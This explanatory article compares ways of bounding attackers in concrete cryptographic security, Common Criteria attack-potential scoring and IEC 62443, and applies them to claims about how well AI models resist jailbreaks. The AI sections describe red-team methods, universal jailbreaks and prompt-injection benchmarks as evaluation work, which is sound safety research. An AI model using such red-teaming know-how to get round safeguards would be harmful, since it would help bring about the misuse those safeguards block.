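# Grading attackers by capability in AI assurance

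## What it means to bound an attacker

Security engineers usually promise only that a product will withstand attackers up to a certain strength, which they define by limits on time, money, skill, knowledge of the product and access to it. An *attacker class* is the set of attackers within a given set of these limits. A *bounded-adversary assumption* is the premise that a guarantee has to hold only against attackers within a stated class. Two established systems of standards rest on this assumption, the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying IT products such as smartcards, and IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. Claims of the same type have begun to appear about AI models, where the choice of limits is still open.

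A jailbreak is an input, or a way of constructing inputs, that gets a model to help with a request it should refuse. One success refutes the claim that "nobody can jailbreak this model", but no number of failures can establish it, because someone who hasn't tried yet, or who tried only for a week, might still succeed. The claim is easier to test if it limits the attacker, as in "An attacker who sees only the model's answers, spends less than $30,000 and sends at most 10,000 requests has less than a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak that works on most questions about making chemical weapons." A tester can recruit people who fit this description, give them the money and the requests, and count how many succeed. If 300 independent attempts all fail, she has good grounds to reject a success rate of 1% or more for people like these, since such a rate would produce 300 straight failures less than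 5% of the time. This doesn't prove the claim, which covers even the best attacker who fits the description, because the 300 may not include that person. But an experiment could contradict the claim, and readers can see whom it leaves out, such as someone who sends 20,000 requests or has stolen the model.

One example is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided jailbreaks against each of several leading models. They excluded attacks that adapt to a particular target through repeated queries. Where they found no jailbreak that worked broadly, they gave a lower bound on the cost of finding one, valid for an attacker who follows the same procedure. They also wrote that meeting their standard "does not guarantee a secure model", an appropriate caveat for such a narrow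 class of attacker.

### Safeguards, access and the arguments built on them

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from helping with harmful requests. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term for technical interventions by developers that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a wider set of safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse, screens inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, checks customers' identities, bans accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and patches its models every 24 hours.

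A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable technique that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. Authors differ on what qualifies. Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% in at least one of the domains they tested. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that the technique be automatic or trivial to carry out and that the answers match what a model without safeguards would give. A model might have a universal jailbreak under the looser definition but not the stricter one, so anyone making a bounded claim needs to specify which definition they are using.

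Limits on access come in three broad kinds, which *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) sets out for attacks on the privacy of training data. With *black-box access*, an attacker sends inputs and sees only outputs. With *white-box access*, she sees the weights, the numbers that training has fixed inside the model, and everything computed from them. With *grey-box access*, she sees some internals, such as output probabilities. (The boundaries are not quite standard, since *SoK* allows a black-box interface to return a confidence for each answer.) *SoK* also includes the *query budget*, the number of requests an attacker can send before being stopped or giving up, in its definition of the interface, which counts requests and returns nothing once the count passes the limit.

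*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on data of one's choosing, and *fine-tuning rights* are the permission or ability to do so. These rights don't require seeing the model's weights, since a customer may have them through a developer's hosted service.

Limits on an attacker can appear in safety cases and in assume-guarantee contracts. AISI describes a *safety case* for AI as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes their definition, which requires a body of evidence to support the argument. An *assume-guarantee contract* is a promise that one component will behave in a stated way if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives an example for AI agents that test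 the security of other systems. Its attacker controls the system under test and can feed the agent any content from it, and the formal guarantees hold under listed assumptions. A bounded-adversary assumption fits in the "assume" half of such a contract, so an attacker who exceeds the limits makes the promise inapplicable and does not show that the component broke it.

### Time, queries and probability

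In the 1990s, cryptographers worked out the exact form of a bounded claim, which they called *concrete security*. Earlier theorists had mostly proved statements such as "an attacker with polynomially bounded running time has a negligible chance of success", which describe what happens as keys grow ever longer. A bank with one cipher and one key length could learn little from such results. Bellare (1999) wrote in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that practitioners need numbers.

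*The Security of Cipher Block Chaining* (Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway, 1994) defines what it means for an attacker to break a scheme in terms of three quantities: running time t, number of queries q and advantage ε. Negating this definition gives the form of a security guarantee, in which a scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if no attacker with running time t and q queries succeeds with probability above ε.

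The symbol q counts interactions with the live system. Suppose a bank card has a random four-digit PIN and blocks itself after three wrong entries. A thief gets three tries (q = 3) at 10,000 possible codes, so ε is 0.03%, and a faster computer does not help her. The symbol t counts work the attacker does on her own. A cipher with a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible keys (2⁵⁶). An attacker with time to try 2⁴⁶ of them has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the right one, and doubling her time doubles that chance. The symbol ε measures the attacker's success, and what counts as success depends on the game. If she could win half the time by guessing, the 1994 paper measures how far she exceeds that rate, so being right 51% of the time gives ε = 0.01.

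Bellare and colleagues insisted on keeping t and q separate because the designer of a system can often limit q, for instance by changing the key after a certain amount of traffic, but nobody can limit how long an attacker computes. If the thief copies a scrambled record of the PIN off the card's chip, she can check guesses on her own machine, where no counter limits her attempts. She can try all 10,000 PINs in well under a second, so a guarantee that was excellent at q = 3 is worth nothing. An AI developer is in much the same position, because it can count requests and close accounts but cannot stop anyone practising on a different model.

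Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway analysed the CBC MAC, a widely used method, especially in banking, for attaching a short tag to a message so that the receiver can verify who sent it. The method runs the message block by block through a cipher. The journal version of their paper, *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code* (2000), bounds the attacker's advantage by the sum of two terms. The first is the attacker's advantage against the cipher itself, given comparable time and mq examples of its behaviour, where m is the number of blocks in a message. The second is q²m²/2^(l−1), where l is the length of a block in bits.

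For an idealised cipher that behaves as a random function, an attacker's advantage is at most 1.5 × q²m²/2^l, whatever her computing power. Here q is the number of messages whose tags she collects, m is the number of blocks in each message, and l is the block length in bits. If the blocks are 128 bits long and she collects the tags of 2³⁰ messages (about a billion) of 16 kilobytes each, her advantage stays below 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Because q is squared, doubling the number of messages quadruples the bound. With the 64-bit blocks of DES, the US standard cipher at the time, the same traffic pushes the bound far above 1, where it no longer guarantees anything because a probability can't exceed 1.

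### Derived bounds and estimated bounds

The number 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ follows from a proof, not from attempts to forge tags. The first term of the general bound comes from a *reduction*, which Bellare explains as a wrapper. Given any program that breaks the scheme, he can add a little code around it to make a program that breaks the underlying cipher. So if the cipher is hard to break, the scheme is too, even with attacks nobody has thought of. Known attacks are still useful because they show how much stronger the scheme could be than the proof guarantees. One attack breaks the CBC MAC after roughly 2^(l/2) messages, and the proof rules out success with substantially fewer, so together they establish its true strength fairly closely.

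The bound still rests on an estimate. No one has proved that any practical cipher is hard to break, and Bellare and colleagues say that the figure a user plugs in for that difficulty is necessarily "conjectural", taken from the current state of code-breaking. But the estimate concerns one small, fixed cipher that specialists have attacked for years, and the rest of the bound follows from it mathematically.

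Product certification can't rest on a hard mathematical problem that an attacker would have to solve. Evaluators instead collect the attacks they know, try them on the product, and estimate what the successful ones would require of an attacker. Safeguards on AI models are in the same situation, because a person can talk a model out of a refusal without solving such a problem. The procedure in Clymer and colleagues relies on estimation throughout. Their attacker class is the "novice", an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. Members of a red team, who are employed to defeat the safeguards, work through a set of harmful requests, and each produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves and extrapolates to forecast how much effort novices would need. A cleverer red team could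 have lowered that forecast.

A derived bound can fail too, usually because real attackers do something that the definition of the attacker left out. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) collects examples. In 2009 a cryptographer published a rigorous security proof for Bluetooth's pairing procedure. In 2018 two others broke every implementation with a simple attack that succeeded a quarter of the time. The proof had covered a version of the procedure in which the devices compare slightly more information than they do in reality. Some other attacks measure how long a receiver takes to check a message tag, which neither t nor q accounts for. Koblitz and Menezes conclude that "proof" has a conditional meaning in cryptography, and they prefer the word "argument".

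Research on language models has adopted cryptography's notation faster than its proofs. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) objects that a bare success rate ignores the resources an attack used, and instead defines the probability of a jailbreak within a fixed number of strategies and of conversational turns per strategy. This resembles a (q, ε) statement, but in cryptography ε is the maximum success probability over all attackers with the given resources. A benchmark reports results only for the attackers it ran, and a better attacker with the same resources would score higher.

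*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) explicitly separates its definition of security for AI agents, which covers all efficient adversaries, from its experiments, which check only whether an exact marker string planted in untrusted text appears in the output. A violation proves insecurity, but Alpay and Alpay say that finding no violations doesn't establish security in general, since a model could leak a secret in paraphrase.

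They derive one bound, which relies on a filter that deletes the secret string before the model reads the input. If the filter works, the model can emit the string only by inventing it. Suppose the filter misses 2% of cases, the model would invent the string 0.1% of the time, and a final check on the agent's actions overlooks at most 5% of violations. The formula then caps the risk of a forbidden action at about 0.1%. The bound's strength comes from ordinary software around the model, which itself contributes only the 0.1% invention rate, and somebody has to measure that rate.

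In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proves a bound on the model's own behaviour against a restricted attacker. If a model that issues verdicts keeps its verdict under small changes to the input with an average probability of 97%, attacks limited to such changes succeed at most 3% of the time. For attackers who can rewrite the input freely, Maloyan offers an empirical model but no proof. Most people who jailbreak models are in this second group, so only an estimated bound is available for them.

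### Why attacker classes do not form a ladder

A developer with a sound guarantee against one class of attackers can safely judge which other classes it covers by comparing their limits one by one. If no limit on class A is higher than the matching limit on class B, every attacker in A also belongs to B, so a guarantee against B also holds against A. If A has the higher limit on one axis and B on another, the comparison doesn't show that a guarantee against either class holds against the other. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order.

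| Attacker | Requests | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 1,000 | answers |
| Persistent outsider | 1,000,000 | answers |
| Trusted partner | 1,000 | answers and output probabilities |
| Persistent partner | 1,000,000 | answers and output probabilities |

A guarantee against the persistent partner covers every attacker in the table, and a guarantee against any of them covers the casual user. But a guarantee against the persistent outsider does not cover the trusted partner, or vice versa. The partner learns more from each request and might succeed within 200 requests on a model that has withstood a million from the outsider. On another model, the outsider might succeed by making many more requests, while the probabilities the partner sees might not help.

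A bound against attackers with one kind of access may not hold against attackers with another, and cryptography has proven examples. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) counted five resources separately: running time, the number of encryptions an attacker can request, the volume of text in them, the number of decryptions, and the volume of text in those. They proved tight bounds for three common encryption methods against attackers who can request only encryptions. Simple, well-known attacks defeat all three methods once the attacker can also request decryptions. An attacker who can request a few decryptions may therefore break a method that is secure against someone with a billion encryptions.

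The axes are not independent, either. Salem and colleagues note that white-box access includes every black-box power, but also that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a model from its answers and then proceed as if she had white-box access. A large query budget may therefore let in attackers whom the limit on access was meant to keep out. Fine-tuning rights don't follow from the other axes, since a researcher who inspects weights on the developer's premises may not be allowed to train the model, while a paying customer may be able to fine-tune it without seeing the weights.

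Clymer and colleagues require a red team that stands in for novice attackers to have at least the affordances of a novice and more competence on average, so that its failures count as evidence about novices. A red team cannot fully meet this requirement, because criminals may get round identity checks by illegal means that it must not use. The paper relies on expert judgement for those cases.

A certificate with a single scale of levels has to rank all attackers on that scale, so somebody must decide how much inside knowledge is equivalent to a month of work. The Common Criteria do this with *attack potential*, a points total for the effort an attack needs, in which more of one factor can make up for less of another.

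## How the Common Criteria score the effort of an attack

To get a Common Criteria certificate, a manufacturer must have its product examined by an accredited laboratory, which tries to break it. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The manufacturer begins by writing a *Security Target*, which describes the product's security functions, the environment it relies on and the intended level of assurance. The Security Target also sets the boundary of the *target of evaluation*, the product as the laboratory will examine it. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro write in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* that a certificate is typically valid for five years but covers only one version in one configuration, so even a security patch formally affects the certificate.

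A guide from IPA, the agency behind Japan's certification scheme, explains how Common Criteria evaluation differs from commercial security testing. Evaluators read the design documents and, at the fourth of the seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL 4) and above, the source code. They count a flaw only if it undermines a function that the Security Target claims, so a bug that lets someone crash the product may not matter. They also exclude attacks that the assumed operating environment would prevent, for instance because the customer must keep the machine in a locked room. They then estimate how much effort each remaining attack would take.

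### What AVA_VAN requires

The standard covers attacks under the code AVA_VAN, for vulnerability assessment and vulnerability analysis. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), by CCMB, the board that maintains the standard, gives the rules for applying it. At each of five levels, evaluators look for possible weaknesses, then act as an attacker of a given strength to test whether those weaknesses can be exploited.

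| Level | Attack potential the product must resist | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Searches public sources |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Also checks the product's documents for common types of weakness, without a fixed plan |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Also reads academic research and follows up anything in the documents that caused concern |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Works through all the design evidence by a method chosen in advance |
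| AVA_VAN.5 | High | As for AVA_VAN.4 |

Going up a level can therefore mean a stronger attacker, a more thorough search for vulnerabilities by the evaluator, or both. A product at AVA_VAN.2 has to resist the same attacker as one at AVA_VAN.1, but the evaluator has searched more thoroughly.

Evaluators leave weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself out of this analysis, because CCMB places them outside the standard. They check only that the product implements the algorithm correctly. If a smartcard uses a cipher, confidence in the cipher has to come from the kind of reasoning that Bellare and colleagues developed. Attack potential covers ways around the cipher, such as reading the key off the chip.

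Whoever writes the Security Target chooses the level. CCMB suggests scoring every attack that the product should withstand and picking a level that covers the highest score. The Security Target may also describe the attacker factor by factor, for example as an expert with specialised equipment, which preserves detail that is lost in a single total.

### The five factors

Evaluators score an attack by what it would demand of the person carrying it out.

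*Elapsed time* is the total time from first suspecting a weakness to completing the attack. *Expertise* means general knowledge of this type of product and how to attack it. A proficient person is familiar with how such products behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. The grade "multiple experts" applies only when separate steps need quite different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient.

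*Knowledge of the target* means information about this particular product. It can be public, restricted (which the developer shares with other companies under non-disclosure agreements), sensitive (which only certain teams at the developer see) or critical (which only a few individuals know).

*Window of opportunity*, the method's closest equivalent to a query budget, measures how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack requires. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and "difficult" if it reaches either of those higher limits. If nobody could notice the attacker and copies are easy to get, access is "unlimited" and scores zero.

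*Equipment* ranges from standard tools that anyone can download to bespoke tools that are very expensive, subject to controls or made specially for the job. Specialised equipment lies in between. CCMB's example is hundreds of PCs linked over the internet.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
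| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

These values are still current. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects some cross-references in the annex that contains them but does not change the values.

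The table scores inside knowledge and time on the same scale. Restricted information adds 3 points, the same as a second month of work. CCMB gives no derivation for such equivalences. It describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments.

Motivation adds no points, although CCMB names it as one of the factors in attack potential. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire more skill and better tools, which the other factors reflect. But except in extreme cases, it is hard to infer from someone's motivation how likely she is to attack.

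### Scoring an attack

IPA gives the example of an expert in information technology who could break a product within two weeks by modifying an attack tool from the internet. Two weeks scores 2 and an expert scores 6. The modified tool counts as specialised equipment, which adds 4. The description doesn't mention inside knowledge or limited access, so the evaluator assumes the worst case for the product, which is public information and unlimited access. Both score 0, so the total is 12.

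The evaluator then looks up the total in a second table.

| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | none |

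The attack scores 12 points, so it needs Enhanced-Basic potential. The product can pass at EAL 1 to EAL 3, which require resistance only to Basic attacks, but it fails at EAL 4, which requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attacks.

In IPA's second example, somebody has published a tool that works on the product as it stands. A proficient person can now succeed in less than a day with standard equipment, so the total is 3 and the product fails at every level.

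### Residual vulnerabilities and the pass rule

A product can be certified even if the laboratory has found a way to break it, as long as no successful attack scores within the range that the product claims to resist. If an attack scores above that range, the evaluator records the weakness as a *residual vulnerability*, which only an attacker above the certified level could exploit. For example, a product with a successful attack worth 21 points fails at AVA_VAN.5, but at AVA_VAN.4 the evaluator records the same attack in the report as a residual vulnerability. The CCMB rules require the evaluator to include the details behind the score for each factor. The damage an attack could do does not affect the verdict because, as Malacario and colleagues note, the method assumes the maximum in every case.

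The record of residual vulnerabilities is only a partial list of what stronger attackers could do. According to IPA, evaluators needn't test an attack that obviously requires more than the claimed level. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, asks evaluators in *Scheme Note 22* (2022) to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the next band up, reasoning that they will typically not have recognised harder attacks. A buyer who faces a much stronger attacker than the certificate covers can therefore learn little from a short list.

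When a manufacturer wants to certify a larger product that contains a certified component, the evaluator also has to recheck the component's list of residual vulnerabilities, since the reason for dismissing one may no longer hold. In CCMB's example, the first evaluation assumed that an operating system service was off, but the larger product switches it on. In the terms of an assume-guarantee contract, the component still satisfies its contract, but the larger product doesn't meet the contract's assumptions.

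The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria and groups these levels into two levels of assurance. Malacario and colleagues report that "substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. In ETSI's *Vulnerability Assessment extension for TVRA* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, "substantial" assurance is meant to minimise the risk from attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" assurance the risk from attackers with significant skills and resources.

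The word "high" means different things in attack potential ratings and EUCC certificates. High attack potential starts at 20 points, but a product can have a "high" EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.3 despite a known attack that scores 14. Buyers who want to know which attackers the certificate covers need the AVA_VAN level as well as the label.

### Does adding the points make sense?

Adding the scores treats the five factors as independent, but CCMB acknowledges that in many cases they aren't, because an attacker can often substitute one for another. Suppose a layman could find a password by guessing for four months, which scores 13. A proficient person with hundreds of linked PCs might find it in a day, which scores 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 7. The same weakness is then in the Enhanced-Basic band when scored for the first attack and in the Basic band when scored for the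 second.

The schemes deal with this by having evaluators score each route separately. IPA tells them to identify every possible attack scenario for a weakness and check that the product resists them all, so the lowest-scoring route decides the verdict. This works as long as the evaluator thinks of that route. A score of 13 means only that the laboratory knows of no route with a lower score, whereas a proved bound would rule one out.

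The factors still overlap somewhat even for a single route. An attack that needs two months of access to a monitored product scores 7 for time and 10 for opportunity, a total of 17. If the attacker can do nearly all the work at home and needs the product only briefly, the total is 7 or 8. Extra points for the risk of discovery are reasonable, but it is less clear that this risk should be worth more than the two months of work.

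The score for time is also capped at 19, so seven months and seventy years score the same. An attack that requires only time therefore never rates above Moderate, and if the table is read literally, a product would fail at AVA_VAN.4 because of an attack that takes a lifetime. An evaluator would presumably overrule that result, since CCMB calls the table a guide. Expertise alone adds even less to the score. If a team of top specialists could break a product in one day with public information and ordinary tools, the attack scores 8 and the product fails at every level. This is sensible, because specialists can write down what they did for others to repeat.

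A more basic limitation is that the total does not include the attack's probability of success. In CCMB's worked example, people unlock a terminal with a numerical code of at least four digits. The digits must all differ and must not form a simple sequence, which leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. The terminal locks after six wrong entries, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking it. She needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours, and the evaluator scores the attack on that average.

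Some attackers succeed much sooner than the average time. Someone who tries for only an hour has a 1.2% chance of success. This hardly matters for this terminal, because an average of 42 hours already puts the attack in the lowest band. But if a code takes 13 months to guess on average, the attack scores 19 points for time, even though an attacker who gives up after a month, an effort worth 4 points, has about a 4% chance of success. The ε of concrete security expresses this chance directly. CCMB lets evaluators depart from the table when an attack relies on an unlikely event, but gives no rule for how far.

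The method also scores attacks one at a time. CCMB warns that several weaknesses that are each hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together, because using one can help an attacker reach another. Again, the evaluator has to notice the combination to correct the score.

### How much depends on judgement

The worked example of the terminal also shows how loosely people can apply the table. CCMB gives the attack a total of 1, for a layman who needs a few days and has "easy" access. By the table, an attack that takes up to a week and easy access score 1 each, for a total of 2. Under a strict reading, easy access means less than a day, so 42 hours requires "moderate" access and the total is 5. CCMB adds that the result falls below Basic, although the Basic band starts at 0. All three totals fall in the lowest band, which is ten points wide, so the verdict is the same.

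The other bands are narrower, so a small disagreement between evaluators can decide whether a product passes. The Enhanced-Basic band covers only four points, and most single steps on the scales for expertise, knowledge and equipment are worth three or four. In IPA's first example, the attacker was an expert and the attack scored 12 in total. If a second evaluator thought that a proficient person could manage the same attack in the same time, the total would be 9, and a product that had passed at EAL 1 to EAL 3 would fail.

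IPA says the methodology is designed to produce the same results whichever accredited laboratory applies it. Malacario and colleagues, who work at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, endorse an earlier criticism that it is too generic, abstract and subjective. When they needed a set of scored vulnerabilities for an experiment, they took all 20 from a single evaluator at the agency's laboratory, because different evaluators might interpret the factors differently. This shows that practitioners worry about disagreement between evaluators, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree. A proper test would have several laboratories score the same attacks independently, then count how often they chose the same band.

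The experiment tested whether a formula could do part of the evaluator's job. Its input was the exploitability component of CVSS, a scoring system that security teams worldwide use for published software flaws. Malacario and colleagues converted this score linearly to attack potential, matching the most exploitable flaws to 0 points and the least exploitable to 24. The formula produced the same band as the evaluator for 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities, a lower band for four and a higher one for four. With so few cases and only one evaluator, this is weak evidence about any formula, but a 40% error rate is far too high for deciding certificates. The team suggests collecting more data and writing a user guide to help evaluators apply the factors consistently.

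Developers have an interest in these judgements too. They have to fix the product or assume safer surroundings if an attack scores just below the top of the claimed range, but need not change anything if it scores just above. The developer is also often the best source of information, since the grade for knowledge of the target depends on who has seen the design documents. In Sweden, CSEC lets developers help analyse whether a known vulnerability applies to their product, but requires the evaluator to verify that what they provide is reasonable. The certification body is a further check, and CCMB leaves each national scheme to decide how to make sure that evaluators are competent, for example by having them present their findings or by redoing some of their work.

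The schemes address inconsistent scores mainly through guidance for particular technologies. CCMB tells evaluators to ask their certification body whether the general values need adjusting. Under the CCMB corrections, evaluators working at AVA_VAN.5 should also use any guidance their national scheme recognises for special technical areas. Smartcard laboratories, for example, share rules that score the discovery of an attack separately from its reuse. For software, ISO/IEC (2012), the international standards bodies, published guidance that bases the search for vulnerabilities on two public catalogues, one of common weaknesses and one of common attack patterns. Shared guides should help most with familiar attacks, which laboratories can compare with an agreed example. For a new type of attack, the evaluator must rely on the general table and her own judgement.

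A more radical option is to leave less to the evaluator's judgment. ISO/IEC (2022) distinguishes attack-based evaluation, in which evaluators look for ways to break the product, from specification-based evaluation, in which they check it against detailed requirements. Laboratories are more likely to agree about a prescribed check than about the skill an attack requires, but prescribed checks may miss unforeseen attacks.

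### Published attacks and real attackers

IPA's two examples differ mainly in whether a ready-made tool is available, and that difference is worth 9 points. A product that passes at EAL 3 could therefore fail once someone publishes an attack tool online. Faster hardware can have a similar effect by shortening the time an attack takes. IPA tells evaluators to score attacks on current information, even if they have evaluated a similar product before. Under the CSEC rules in Sweden, evaluators should repeat their search of vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed before the final report. After the certificate is issued, under EUCC, the certificate holder should have newly discovered vulnerabilities assessed, which Malacario and colleagues describe as a time-consuming process for everyone involved.

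Even an up-to-date laboratory may underestimate the attackers it imitates. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued that laboratories were two steps behind because their resources were limited, while those of real-world attackers were practically unlimited. He expected laboratories to do better with products in restricted environments, where attackers struggle to get access or inside knowledge. When anyone can buy a product and take it apart, a laboratory has to compete with everybody who tries. His conference talk included no measurements, so it doesn't establish how large the gap was or whether it has since narrowed.

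One of his complaints still applies to the current text. At the two lowest levels, AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, CCMB doesn't expect evaluators to know about attacks from particular conference papers or university theses. But once a paper has explained an attack and someone has released a tool for it, a proficient person may be able to carry it out in an afternoon. That scores 3 points, well within the Basic range. An evaluator can therefore follow the rules for these levels and still miss an attack that the product is required to resist.

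## How IEC 62443 ties protection levels to types of attacker

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, the computers and networks that run factories, power stations and railway signals. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops it jointly with a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA). Some parts are for plant operators, others for the integrators that assemble control systems or the suppliers that make the components. IEC 62443 grades protection by the type of attacker it should keep out and lists controls for each grade, whereas the Common Criteria grade an attack by the effort it needs.

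Engineers first divide the plant into *zones*, groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and *conduits*, the communication channels that connect the zones. Jens Braband (2016) explains in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* that every device, program and operator belongs to exactly one zone. In his example, the conduit between two safety zones with equal requirements is an encrypted tunnel. A conduit between zones with different requirements may need a filter or a one-way link. Dividing the plant this way lets a company spend more on protecting the controller that shuts down a boiler than on protecting the screen that displays yesterday's output.

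### Four levels, four types of attacker

Each zone and conduit needs an *IEC security level*, one of four levels of protection that the standards define by the violation each is meant to prevent.

| IEC security level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
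| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

IEC security level 1 hardly involves an attacker. It covers accidents and casual misuse, such as an employee who opens the wrong menu and changes a setting. Safety engineers already guard against much of this. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) compared the 41 requirements for this level with railway safety standards. The standards directly covered more than half of the requirements, and railway systems usually met another quarter through good practice.

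The definitions give no figures, so a reader can't tell whether "moderate resources" means $10,000 or $1 million. A Common Criteria evaluator, by contrast, can look up how many points a month of work is worth. The definitions also make resources, skills and motivation rise together, which they often don't in real people. For example, a dismissed technician who knows the plant intimately and badly wants to harm it, but has no money, fits none of the four descriptions.

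Braband describes a German guideline for railway signalling that deals with such cases by grading resources and know-how separately, each from 2 to 4. The technician has low resources (2) and system-specific know-how (3), and the guideline's table gives this combination a provisional level of 3. An attacker with extended resources always gets a 4, even with only common know-how, because she can hire experts, while an attacker with extended know-how but low resources gets a 3. The result then drops by one level if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace her, or if the attack could do little harm to safety. It drops by only one level even if all three are true. If several types of attacker are realistic, the highest result counts.

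### Why a level has seven values

A zone may need strong protection in one respect and little in another, so IEC 62443 divides security into seven *foundational requirements*. An IEC security level is strictly a vector with one value for each requirement. Gilsinn and Schierholz (2010) introduced the vector in *Security Assurance Levels*, arguing that security is much harder than safety to express as a single number.

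IEC gives (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) as an example of a zone's vector, and Braband gives (4,2,3,1,2,3,2). Suppose controller A offers the first set of protection levels and controller B offers the second.

| Foundational requirement | What it concerns | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Who is using the system | 3 | 4 |
| Use control | What each user may do | 3 | 2 |
| System integrity | Preventing unauthorised changes | 3 | 3 |
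| Data confidentiality | Keeping information secret | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | Limiting where data can travel | 2 | 2 |
| Timely response to events | Noticing and reporting violations | 1 | 3 |
| Resource availability | Keeping essential functions running | 3 | 2 |

Neither controller is better overall. A has higher values for use control and availability, and B has higher values for identification and response to events, so neither can serve a zone that needs everything the other offers. Adding the values gives 16 for A and 17 for B, but the sums are meaningless because the values are ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much larger than the step from 3 to 4. An operator who wants one model of controller for both zones needs one rated at least (4,3,3,1,2,3,3).

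With four values for each of seven requirements, there are 16,384 possible vectors. If two are drawn at random, the chance that one is at least as high as the other in every position is only about 7%. Real products probably vary less than random vectors, and some industries don't need most of the vectors. For railway signalling, Braband proposes four. Confidentiality and availability stay at 1 because they have little effect on safety, and the other five values are always equal because those requirements depend on one another. These four vectors can be ranked from lowest to highest, but the ranking only suits buyers who care mainly about safety.

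### Following one zone from target to operation

The same vector has three uses. The operator sets a *target level* for each zone after assessing its risks. The supplier declares a *capability level*, the most a product can provide when correctly configured and integrated. The *achieved level* is what the running system provides.

The operator of a waterworks could set the target for its chemical dosing zone by a procedure that Braband recommends. She would start with 1 for all seven values and then work through possible attacks. In his illustration, one scenario exposes weak log-ins and user rights, so the vector becomes (2,2,1,1,1,1,1). Another exposes a problem with integrity. If raising that value to 2 isn't enough, she tries (2,2,3,1,1,1,1). After each change she checks all the scenarios again, since a new control can affect several of them. Suppose she settles on (2,2,3,1,1,1,1).

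The integrator uses the target to compile a list of requirements from IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the series on whole systems. The best controller on the market has a declared capability of (2,1,3,1,1,1,1). It falls short on use control because the operator can't change the permissions the supplier has set for each role. The integrator can still use it by adding a *compensating countermeasure*, such as a gateway that checks each user's permissions before passing on a command. IEC allows this if the designers document it. This allowance also helps plants with decades-old equipment that nobody can upgrade.

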